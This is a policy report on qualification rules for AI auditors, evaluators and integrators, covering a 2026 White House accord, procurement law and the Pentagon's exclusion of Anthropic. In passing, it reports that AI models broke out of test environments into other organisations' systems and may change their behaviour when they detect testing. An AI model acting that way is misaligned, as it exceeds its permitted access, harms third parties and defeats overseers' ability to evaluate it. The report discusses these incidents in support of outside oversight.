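# Who May Audit Advanced AI: Qualification Rules for Auditors, Evaluators and Integrators

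## What it means to qualify an auditor, evaluator or integrator of AI

A qualification regime is the set of rules and bodies that decide who may do a kind of work or bid for it. Company accountants and aircraft inspectors work under long-standing regimes, but the people who audit and test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly do not. A company that trains AI models can usually hire whomever it likes to check them, on terms that outsiders rarely see. Several governments and industry bodies now want to change this but disagree about how.

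On 3 December 2026, officials of the Trump administration met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the six companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The agreement does not define "auditor", so a company could meet the deadline by hiring an accounting firm, a nonprofit that tests models for knowledge of biological weapons, or a consultancy that helped design the safeguards under review.

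### The White House accord of September 2026

The December promise sets a date for an earlier one. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general; see Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #83*.) Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* gives most of the text, which is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and asks each company for four layers of controls and audits. Internal controls are to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep models from hacking into other systems. An internal team then checks that those controls work and fixes any that don't. Each company must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator",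 who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. An independent board committee receives all the reports.

None of this has legal force. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the signatories acknowledged that it may one day make sense to turn its steps into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The December meeting added a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards and aimed to have the board committees meet by then. However, Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

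Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain from a rule that required it, but the accord does leave these questions open.

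Demand for outside checks had grown over the year. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) records that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta then disclosed further incidents. By the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Illinois adopted the first state audit mandate, and California passed one law setting standards for organisations that verify AI and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all.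 No pressure*.

The accord also marked a change in the administration's position. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. Qualification rules can therefore exclude auditors for their opinions, which is one reason it matters who writes them.

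### Four kinds of work, and the access each needs

The September text of the promise provides for an "auditor or evaluator" who checks whether a company's controls work, while the December version provides for an auditor who monitors the safety of models. A firm that is good at one of these jobs may be unfit for the other.

An auditor here is a third party, neither the system's developer nor its customer, that checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard or law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for such audits, separates two activities that an audit can combine. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Both require deep access to non-public material such as internal records,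 test results and company procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that, by this standard, nobody at the end of 2025 was yet auditing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves, usually by giving it questions or staged scenarios and analysing the responses. Some of this needs only "black-box" access, meaning that the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs as any customer would. Repeating a developer's own tests requires more access, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. Evaluators also need enough time with the model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit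 that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before release, narrowed its assessment to fit, and then received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard on the conditions evaluators need, puts the time often needed for an independent evaluation at 20 business days or more.

A red-teamer is an evaluator who attacks the system being tested. The Frontier Model Forum describes this work as structured attempts to get around a model's safeguards with the techniques a malicious person might use. The red-teamer needs access to the system with its safeguards switched on, and can test it better with documents that explain how the safeguards work. Those documents would also help a real attacker, so a qualification test for red-teamers has to cover trustworthiness and security as well as skill.

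An integrator builds a developer's model into a customer's systems, such as a hospital's records or a ministry's case files. It needs access to the customer's data and networks but rarely to the model's internals. Since it does not check anyone's claims, buyers worry less about its independence than about its competence and security. An integrator can also count as a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* does not cover firms that only install other companies' models, but it treats a firm as a developer once it significantly extends a model's abilities, through further training or by adding major features such as tool use.

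The assembled system may still need an audit, and this is where roles are least settled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of writing on such "system integration audits", sets three conditions for calling something an audit: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and attention to the risks of the system as a whole. More than half the documents reviewed specify no explicit auditor role, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. About two-thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals, so these figures describe an immature literature better than they describe what firms do. Still, they suggest that a buyer who asks for an integration audit today may get an evaluation that is called an audit but does not meet these conditions.

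This distinction matters for the accord because determining whether a company's monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" is an auditor's job and requires the company's internal records. An evaluator with black-box access might catch a safeguard failing but could not establish that the company monitored its models properly during training.

### Why the quality of an audit is hard to see

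Economists use the term "credence good" for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Medical treatment and car repairs are the usual examples, and an AI audit fits the description well.

An example with invented figures shows the difficulty. Suppose that safety controls work at nine developers in ten. A careful auditor catches four of every five failures, a careless one catches one in ten, and neither raises false alarms. The careful auditor will issue a clean report 92% of the time and the careless one 99% of the time. If the careful auditor examined six developers, the number that signed the accord, there would be about a 61% chance that all six reports were clean. An outsider would need dozens of reports from similar clients to tell the two auditors apart by their results.

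*Frontier AI Auditing* finds that system cards, the documents developers publish alongside new models, sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, often omit details of method and sometimes leave the evaluators unnamed. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Readers of a favourable report often cannot tell whether the evaluator found no problems, looked in the wrong place, or found problems that the report left out.

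Later events are also weak evidence of an audit's quality. Most years would pass without a disaster even if the audit were bad, and an incident can follow a good audit because the science of testing is poor enough that a skilled, honest and careful evaluator can be wrong. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much beyond the settings of the test, and evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A second team could repeat the work, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that full replication takes a lot of time and computing power, may require secrets that the developer cannot securely share, and is harder because the same model does not always give the same output.

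Financial auditors have faced a version of this problem for far longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. It also describes a persistent "expectations gap", in which the public believes an audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors promise less than that.

Hidden quality also distorts the market. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that careful developers bear the cost of safety while less careful ones make similar claims more cheaply. The same reasoning applies to auditors. Thorough audits cost more, and firms will struggle to charge more for them if the reports look much like cheap ones. The problem is worse when the audited company is the customer, since it may prefer a lenient auditor.

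One answer is approval, which moves the judgement to a body better placed to make it, since that body can read auditors' working files, question their staff and compare many engagements. Approval is still an indirect signal, because most approving bodies examine training, independence and method, and seldom check whether past conclusions proved right. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, favours having evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of their work. This suits model tests better than audits, whose evidence often has to stay confidential.

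### Five forms of approval

"Approved" can mean very different things. The table runs from the loosest form to the strictest.

| Form | Who decides | What the decision tests | What an unapproved firm may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The office that keeps a public register | Whether the applicant has supplied the required information; usually not competence | Usually the same work, unless a law makes registration compulsory |
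| Certification | A third party, often private | Whether a person, product or organisation meets a published standard | The same work, without the certificate |
| Accreditation | A body that assesses other assessors | Whether an organisation is competent to certify, test or inspect within a stated scope | Offer the service, though buyers and regulators may disregard its findings |
| Designation | A public authority | Whether a body meets the authority's criteria for a particular task | Often the same work, for clients who do not need a designated body |
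| Licence | A public authority acting under a law | Whether the applicant meets the conditions set in that law | None of the licensed work |

California's registry of evaluators is an example of registration. Certification is more confusing because the certificate may belong to the auditor or to the thing audited. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* notes that third-party auditors in American aviation must complete training in a quality-management standard called AS9100, which is a requirement on the auditor. By contrast, the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC recently paired SOC 2, an established examination of firms' controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that involves quarterly technical testing of AI agents. A customer who sees an AIUC-1 certificate learns something about the agent but has to trust that the tester is competent.

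Accreditation is meant to establish trust in auditors by checking them. The relevant international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, specifies who may audit and certify a company's system for managing AI. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) criticises the standard for governing the auditor's impartiality but not the evidence on which an audit rests. An accredited firm could therefore be free of conflicts of interest and still have examined very little evidence.

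Under both designation and licensing, a public authority decides who qualifies, but the two differ in whether anyone else may do the work. In the European Union, member states designate "notified bodies" to assess certain products before sale. Several American laws and bills use the term "independent verification organisation" for a body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI. If a law requires an audit and accepts one only from a designated body, designation is in effect a licence to do that audit. A large public buyer can make a voluntary certificate work in much the same way by refusing to deal with anyone who lacks it.

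A law can also require an audit without approving any auditors. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, the law's definition of an independent auditor covers only impartiality. The White House accord requires independence but doesn't define it.

### Four positions and what divides them

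Four positions have formed on what should fill the gap. Supporters of licensing, the approach associated with a bill in Congress called the FRONTIER Act, want the government to decide who may do audits that the law requires. Supporters of registration would have the state publish who the evaluators are, perhaps with a voluntary designation, and leave the choice to buyers. A third group favors accreditation and professional standards modeled on accounting. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes this position and proposes tiered credentials that an oversight body could revoke. A fourth group would leave the field open, arguing that official requirements could exclude researchers whom developers can already shut out. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats, a pattern that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*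 (2026) traces through earlier research.

Much of the dispute is about who chooses and pays the auditor. Developers generally pick their own evaluators today, and some have begun to let them work inside the company. If an approval scheme lets developers choose and pay their auditors, it may certify firms that still depend on their clients' goodwill.

People also disagree about whether approval raises quality or protects firms that are already approved. Desai's call for minimum qualifications can be read as a remedy for quality being hard to observe, as an established firm's case for keeping out cheaper rivals, or as both.

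It is unclear whether enough firms would qualify. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organisations, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. A demanding test would leave fewer, and developers legally required to have an audit would have to wait for one or persuade the authorities to relax the test.

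## How buyers screen suppliers: pre-qualification, approved lists and tender criteria

Governments were screening suppliers long before anyone audited AI, and procurement law sets out how public bodies must do it. The law applies to a ministry that buys an audit of its own AI system, but not to a private developer that hires an auditor. It also shows what tends to go wrong when someone decides which firms may compete.

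In the European Union, Directive 2014/24/EU sets common rules that each member state writes into national law (consolidated text, EUR-Lex 2024). The United Kingdom replaced its version of those rules with the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025. American federal agencies follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), whose Part 9 covers contractor qualifications.

The European and American rules are both changing. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a single regulation, directly binding in every member state, to replace the 2014 directive and two related ones. National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act* (2026) reports that the EU institutions aim to finish negotiating by the end of 2027, so the directive remains the law for now. In the United States, *Part 9* (2026) is unchanged in the official code, but agencies mostly work from a rewritten text,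 *FAR Overhaul*. GSA, which buys for much of the federal government, requires its staff to use the new text, and defence buyers have had to use it since 17 February under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026).

The American code and the overhaul text now number their sections differently, and in one place they also differ in substance. Section 9.104-2 of the code covers "special standards", which let an official require unusual expertise or facilities for a particular purchase. A requirement that AI auditors know the field would fit there, but the overhaul text leaves the section empty. A permanent version, proposed on 18 September, would use the number for guidance on applying the general standards, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

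### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a ministry in an EU country wants an independent audit of an AI system that helps its staff decide benefit claims, and expects to pay €400,000. The EU's common procurement rules apply to central-government services from about €140,000, and the Commission's proposal would roughly keep that threshold (Mondaq, *New EU Public Procurement Regime*, 2026). The ministry must therefore publish a notice and let firms compete.

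Before writing the notice, the ministry may ask firms in the market for advice. If a firm that advised it also wants to bid, the ministry must give rivals the same information and enough time to use it, and may exclude the adviser only if nothing else would keep the competition fair. This situation will come up often in AI auditing, because most of the people who can explain what an audit should cover also sell audits.

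The ministry then checks for exclusion grounds, which concern a firm's conduct and interests more than its skill. It must exclude firms with convictions for offences such as corruption, fraud or money laundering, and firms that owe taxes under a binding decision. It may exclude a firm for grave professional misconduct, for failures that led to the early termination of a previous public contract, or for a conflict of interest that milder measures cannot resolve. A firm can regain eligibility by paying compensation, cooperating with investigators and changing the staff and procedures behind the misconduct. If it does not, exclusion lasts at most five years after a conviction and three years after other misconduct, unless a court has fixed the period.

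American agencies can debar a firm from federal contracts, and the grounds for this can reflect political aims that have little to do with competence. Wiley notes that the September proposal would add to those grounds breach of a planned clause on "DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion).

Buyers then apply selection criteria to judge whether a bidder is fit to do the work. The directive allows only three kinds: suitability to pursue the profession (such as entry in a trade register), economic and financial standing, and technical and professional ability. Firms first submit a standard self-declaration, and normally only the intended winner has to produce the supporting documents. British buyers call their version "conditions of participation", which may cover only legal and financial capacity or technical ability.

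In the United States, the equivalent is a finding of "responsibility". *FAR Overhaul* requires the contracting official to be satisfied that the firm has adequate money, skills and equipment (or can get them), can meet the schedule, and has a satisfactory record of performance and integrity. Officials generally check this after offers arrive, and mainly for the firms likely to win, which spares the others some paperwork. An official who signs the contract is treated as having made the finding.

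The ministry may now cut the qualified firms to a shortlist. This is pre-qualification in its strict form, since a firm left off the shortlist cannot submit an offer. The ministry must publish objective rules for choosing the shortlist and invite at least five firms, or three if it plans to negotiate. If fewer firms qualify, it may proceed with those. Firms normally get at least 30 days to apply and, if invited, at least another 30 to write their offers.

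After this step, the ministry ranks the offers using award criteria. It must publish the weight of each criterion, and the weights can decide the result. Suppose firm A offers to do the audit for €300,000 and scores 60 out of 100 for quality, while firm B asks €360,000 and scores 85. A common formula gives the cheapest offer 100 points for price and the others proportionally fewer, so B gets about 83. If quality counts for 30% of the total and price for the rest, A wins by 88 points to about 84, but if quality counts for 50%, B wins by about 84 to 80.

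The Commission's proposal would give quality a minimum weight of 30% in general and 50% for labour-intensive contracts, according to Mondaq's *New EU Public Procurement Regulation Replaces 2014 Directives* (2026). An AI audit consists mostly of expert time, so it would matter a good deal whether it counted as labour-intensive.

Fitness and quality are hard to separate in this kind of work because the quality of an audit depends heavily on who does it. The directive allows for this by letting buyers score the qualifications and experience of the staff assigned to the contract when these can significantly affect performance. A buyer worried about excluding young firms could require little track record from the firm itself and give marks for the qualifications and experience of the staff it proposes.

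### Standing lists

Running every step for every purchase takes months, so buyers also keep standing lists. Under a framework agreement, a buyer settles terms with one or more firms and then places orders with them for several years. A dynamic purchasing system is an electronic pool that stays open to any firm that meets the selection criteria. Some EU states also keep official lists of approved contractors, and a listed firm is presumed to meet the criteria the list covers. American agencies can keep lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers for particular products. These arrangements differ most in how they treat firms that appear after the list is set up.

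| Instrument | When a new firm can join | How long it runs |
|---|---|---|
| EU framework agreement | When the buyer sets up the next one | Four years, save in exceptional cases |
| EU dynamic purchasing system | At any time, normally with a decision within 10 working days | As long as the buyer states at the start |
| EU official list | At any time | No common limit |
| UK framework | When the buyer sets up the next one | Usually four years |
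| UK open framework | When the buyer reopens it, at least once in the first three years | Up to eight years |
| UK dynamic market | At any time | No fixed limit |
| US qualified bidders list | At any time | The agency must re-examine the requirement within seven years |

Dynamic purchasing systems are the easiest for new suppliers to join, but EU buyers may use them only for common purchases that the market generally offers in the form they need. An audit of an advanced AI model hardly fits that description, so an EU buyer who wants a supplier list has to use a closed framework. British dynamic markets are not limited to common purchases. The European Commission has proposed a "dynamic procedure" that might give EU buyers another option. Mondaq describes it as a pool for recurring purchases, with random selection when too many firms come forward.

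American policy is moving towards greater use of existing contracts. Proposed rules would require agencies to look first to governmentwide contracts marked for "required use" and to get senior approval for exceptions, according to the second part of Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* concludes that holding a place on the right contracts will become more important. How much this hurts newcomers depends on how easily they can join those contracts. ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) reports that the same round of proposals includes procedures for adding and removing firms on contracts with several suppliers.

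### Which requirements shut out new firms

Minimum turnover requirements are the crudest barrier. Under the directive, a buyer may require a yearly turnover of up to twice the contract's value, so the ministry could ask for up to €800,000 for its €400,000 audit. The proposal would cut the cap to half the contract's value, or €200,000 here. The cap can be much higher under a framework agreement, because a buyer that cannot tell how large the simultaneous orders will be may base it on the estimated value of the whole agreement. For a €4 million framework, the buyer could then require a turnover of €8 million, even if most audits under it cost €200,000.

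A small firm can meet a minimum financial requirement by relying on a larger firm's resources, though the buyer may then make both liable for the work. A specialist evaluator could qualify this way through a big consultancy, but would lose some independence. Splitting contracts into smaller lots would help more directly, for example by letting a group that tests only for biological risks bid for that part alone. According to *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*, buyers must already explain why they have not split a contract, and the proposal would require them to actively consider splitting it.

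References from past contracts are a harder problem for AI auditing. A buyer may reasonably want proof that a firm has done similar work, but if nobody was auditing frontier developers at the end of 2025, requiring three completed frontier audits would exclude every firm. American officials cannot find a firm unfit solely because it lacks a relevant track record. British buyers may ask for experience, but not for a past contract with a particular authority. The Commission would stop buyers from requiring public-sector experience unless the contract's complexity justifies it, which would help an evaluator whose clients have all been AI companies.

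Insurance is a smaller hurdle, but suppliers may have to pay for it before they earn anything. EU buyers may require an appropriate level of professional indemnity cover. The British Act bars buyers from requiring insurance for the contract before they award it, so a bidder can promise to buy the cover if it wins. This rule costs buyers almost nothing and should be easy to copy in a scheme for AI auditors.

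Security clearance can be circular. An American company normally needs the prospect of classified work before it can get a clearance for its facilities, because a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. Some AI testing, such as checking whether a model reveals weapons secrets, will still need clearances. In Europe, proposed EU tender rules would let buyers assume that a firm is unfit once they learn that it presents a security concern. Cyprus Mail's *EU proposes simpler public tender rules* (2026) reports that buyers could also restrict some contracts to EU operators, but could not exclude operators from countries with reciprocal trade agreements. Most buyers would gain little from restricting contracts this way in a field with only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

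A requirement for a named certificate favours firms that already hold it. EU buyers must accept equivalent certificates from other bodies, and other proof where a firm could not get the certificate in time through no fault of its own. British buyers must also allow for equivalent qualifications. With AI, it is hard to judge what is equivalent. Few firms yet hold accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006, and an official with no technical background may find it safer to reject an unfamiliar substitute than to defend it.

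*FAR Overhaul* contains the strictest controls on the people who set pre-qualification requirements. Before an agency requires firms to pre-qualify, its head must justify the requirement in writing and estimate what the testing will cost applicants. The agency may impose only the least restrictive requirements that meet its purpose, and it must keep its list open to new firms. It may hire contractors to do the testing only if it does not expect them to benefit from a shortage of qualified firms. Established AI evaluators would have trouble meeting that condition if they tested new ones, although the rule covers federal purchasing, not private accreditation schemes.

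Testing costs can deter small firms. When an agency expects fewer than two manufacturers to compete, it may have to pay for testing a small business if the extra competition is likely to save enough to cover the cost. The September proposal would exempt the Department of Defense from that duty.

### Safeguards, and how far they reach

A rejected firm's main protections are proportionality, equal treatment, published criteria, a right to reasons and a right to challenge the decision. Proportionality limits how demanding each requirement can be, and in EU and British law the requirements must fit the contract. Equal treatment means, for example, that a ministry negotiating with several auditors may not give one of them information that gives it an advantage, and must tell all of them when it changes the specification. Published criteria stop a buyer from inventing a reason to prefer its favourite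 after opening the offers.

Under the directive, a buyer must give a losing bidder reasons within 15 days of a written request, including the relative advantages of the winning offer. The buyer may hold back details that would damage legitimate commercial interests, and an AI audit could involve many such details. EU remedies law makes the buyer wait, normally at least ten days after announcing its choice, so that a loser can go to court before the contract is signed. British law imposes a similar pause of eight working days, and if the buyer learns of a claim during the pause, the award is automatically suspended.

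American firms can file bid protests with the agency, the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims. Schwabe reports that proposed rules would set agencies a target of 35 days to decide protests, which typically take more than 100 days at the Accountability Office. The rules would also let agencies show protesters a redacted copy of the evaluation of their offer, and would discourage existing contractors from protesting merely to delay a successor.

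In the United States, an agency must also consider an offer from a firm that is not on the qualified list if the firm can show that it meets the standard or will meet it before the award date. But the agency need not delay the award to give the firm time to show this. A new evaluator facing a test that takes months may therefore still miss out on the contract.

An evaluator that OpenAI or Google decides not to hire has none of these rights. A private developer does not have to publish its criteria or give reasons, and the evaluator cannot protest to a tribunal. If a government made audits compulsory and kept a list of approved auditors, audit firms would probably gain rights against the government but still have none against the developer choosing from the list.

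### What a short list costs

Screening reduces the number of bidders, and fewer bidders usually means a higher price. A simple model, with invented figures, shows how large the benefit has to be. Suppose that each auditor's cost for a job is equally likely to fall anywhere between $100,000 and $200,000. The auditor with the lowest cost wins and receives the second-lowest cost, as would happen if rivals undercut one another until only one remained. With *n* bidders, the expected price is then:

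$100,000 + $100,000 × 2 ÷ (*n* + 1)

This comes to about $115,000 with 12 bidders, $150,000 with 3 and $167,000 with 2. Most of the benefit of competition therefore comes from the first few bidders, so losing one matters much more in a small field than in a large one.

Now suppose that screening the field from 12 firms to 3 cuts the chance of a worthless audit from 40% to 10%. The buyer pays about $34,600 more to reduce the risk by 30 percentage points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the break-even point: screening pays only when a worthless audit costs the buyer more than about $115,000, on top of the fee, which the buyer pays in any case. (That this equals the price with 12 bidders is a coincidence.)

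A buyer who is free not to commission an audit would always be above that threshold. If the loss is the benefit that a sound audit would have brought, an audit from the screened firms is worth buying only when that benefit exceeds about $167,000, and an unscreened one only when it exceeds about $192,000. The cheap, open contest suits a buyer who must have an audit but cares little about its quality. A developer with a legal duty to commission one could be in that position, since other people would bear much of the harm from a bad audit.

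The model assumes that costs are independent, every eligible firm bids, bidders do not collude and the buyer is risk-neutral. It also assumes that screening is free and that the three firms passing it have costs no higher than the rest. I trust these last two assumptions least. Every $10,000 spent on screening raises the break-even point by about $33,000. If careful auditors had higher costs, and those of the three firms lay between $150,000 and $200,000, the price would be $175,000 and the break-even point about $199,000.

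The result depends even more on whether the screen separates good auditors from bad ones. If turnover and old references predict little about the quality of an AI audit, screening might cut the risk only from 40% to 30%, and the break-even point would rise to about $346,000. Going from three bidders to two would add another $16,700 to the price. Even if that eliminated the remaining 10% risk, it would save money only if a worthless audit cost more than $167,000.

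### Evidence from restricted tenders

Economists have studied the same trade-off in public purchasing, often in Italy, where the rules on inviting bidders change at fixed contract values. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018), in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, compared public works just above a threshold, which had to go to open auction, with works just below it, for which buyers could more easily choose whom to invite. These projects should otherwise be much alike, so a jump in results at the threshold is probably due to the buyers' discretion. With more discretion, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, but the outcomes the study could observe were no worse and may have been better. The result held after controls for corruption and court efficiency in the buyer's region.

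*Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio, Mocetti and colleagues, 2021) reports a result less favourable to discretion. It covers municipal works in Italy from 2009 to 2013. In 2011, Italy raised the ceiling for negotiated awards, in which officials invite a limited number of firms, from €500,000 to €1 million. After the reform, politically connected firms won a larger share of contracts, and the winners had been less productive before they won. The effects were concentrated among lower-quality purchasing bodies. Discretion may therefore be fairly safe with a competent buyer and harmful with a weak one, which would explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

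The American evidence is closest to the worked example. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2022) studies a rule requiring defence buyers to advertise contracts above $25,000 on a public website. Advertising brought in more bidders and lowered prices at award, but the winners performed worse, with more delays and cost overruns. The proposed American rules would raise the threshold to $45,000 for noncommercial purchases.

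Favouritism also accounts for only part of the waste in public purchasing. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, examined what Italian public bodies paid for standardised goods and attributed 83% of the estimated waste to causes that brought officials no private benefit, such as poor skills or burdensome rules. Tighter rules against favouritism would have left most of that waste in place and might have added to it.

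These studies concern building works, defence contracts and standard goods, where buyers can eventually see that a bridge is late or an invoice is inflated. That feedback is probably why discretion did no visible harm in the study by Coviello and colleagues. Buyers who learn which firms deliver can invite them back. Buyers of AI audits mostly can't tell which auditors do good work, so repeat business may reward auditors for being agreeable. Buyers can show favouritism with or without such feedback, so the findings of Baltrunaite and colleagues seem more likely to apply to audits.

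## How AI suppliers and integrators are admitted to government work

An AI company that wants to sell to a US government agency faces the same fitness checks and tenders as any other supplier, along with some further requirements. The agency must accept that the service is secure, there must be a contract through which the agency can order it, and the company must agree to the government's terms of use. Anthropic had obtained the security approvals and the contracts by August 2025, but in 2026 it refused one of the terms and the Pentagon barred it from defence work.

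### Security approval, contracts and terms

For most cloud services, security approval comes through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The supplier documents how it meets a set of security controls, roughly 320 for moderately sensitive data and 410 for the most sensitive unclassified data. An outside assessor tests whether the controls work. An agency then reviews the results and authorises the service, and other agencies can reuse the documentation and test results. Assessors must be accredited, so FedRAMP is one of the few schemes in which a government already controls who may audit AI suppliers. The supplier still chooses and pays its assessor, but a firm that advised on a service may not assess it.

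FedRAMP assessors examine security controls such as access restrictions, encryption and logging. They do not test whether a model gives dangerous answers or changes its behaviour when it detects a test. An agency that buys an authorised AI service therefore knows much more about who can access its data than about how the model behaves.

In March 2025 GSA, which runs the programme, began to redesign it under the name FedRAMP 20x. The new route relies more on automated checks than on long written documents, and suppliers can apply without an agency sponsor. Dropping the sponsor requirement helps new firms most, because they previously needed a government customer before they could be approved. In August 2025 the programme gave priority to AI chat services for federal staff.

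Anthropic held approvals beyond FedRAMP. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon's security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 its Claude models were authorised at the highest FedRAMP level and at the Pentagon's own cloud levels 4 and 5. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also tested each new model before it was used on defence systems, and Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests.

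Once a service is approved, an agency still needs a way to buy it. Many use the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term GSA contracts with terms and prices agreed in advance. It resembles a framework agreement, except that new firms can apply at any time. Agencies can also make their own deals. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August GSA agreed to supply Anthropic's government models to all three branches of government.

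Government agencies often get AI models through integrators. The Pentagon used Claude through partners' platforms, and defence contractors built it into their own products. An order against a developer can therefore force firms that have no dispute with the government to rebuild their products.

The terms of use are the least settled part. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to include terms on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in contracts for language models. By spring 2026 GSA was drafting AI clauses for its schedule contracts, according to Wiley's *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards*. The Pentagon went further on 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include a clause allowing "any lawful use".

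### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers was already looser than its commercial one, and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to drop all remaining restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

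On 24 February Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he warned, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The contradiction between calling the company a danger to national security and treating it as essential later counted against the government in court.

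Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The same day, GSA suspended Claude on USAi, its platform for offering AI models to agencies.

The paperwork came afterwards, starting with a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice the next day that the determination took effect immediately and that it had 30 days to appeal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days from their systems and from the lists and marketplaces through which they buy technology. Anthropic (2026) states in its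 brief to the appeals court that one determination dated 3 March did not reach it until 19 March, after it had sued.

Ordinary debarment, which gives a contractor notice and a chance to respond, would have been slower. Congress allowed shortcuts for supply-chain risks because it had foreign saboteurs in mind.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, each with its own route to court. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), an excluded firm has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On 9 March, Anthropic filed there and also sued in California over the other statute.

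| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation and the wider ban | Exclusion from Pentagon work in force; request for rehearing pending |

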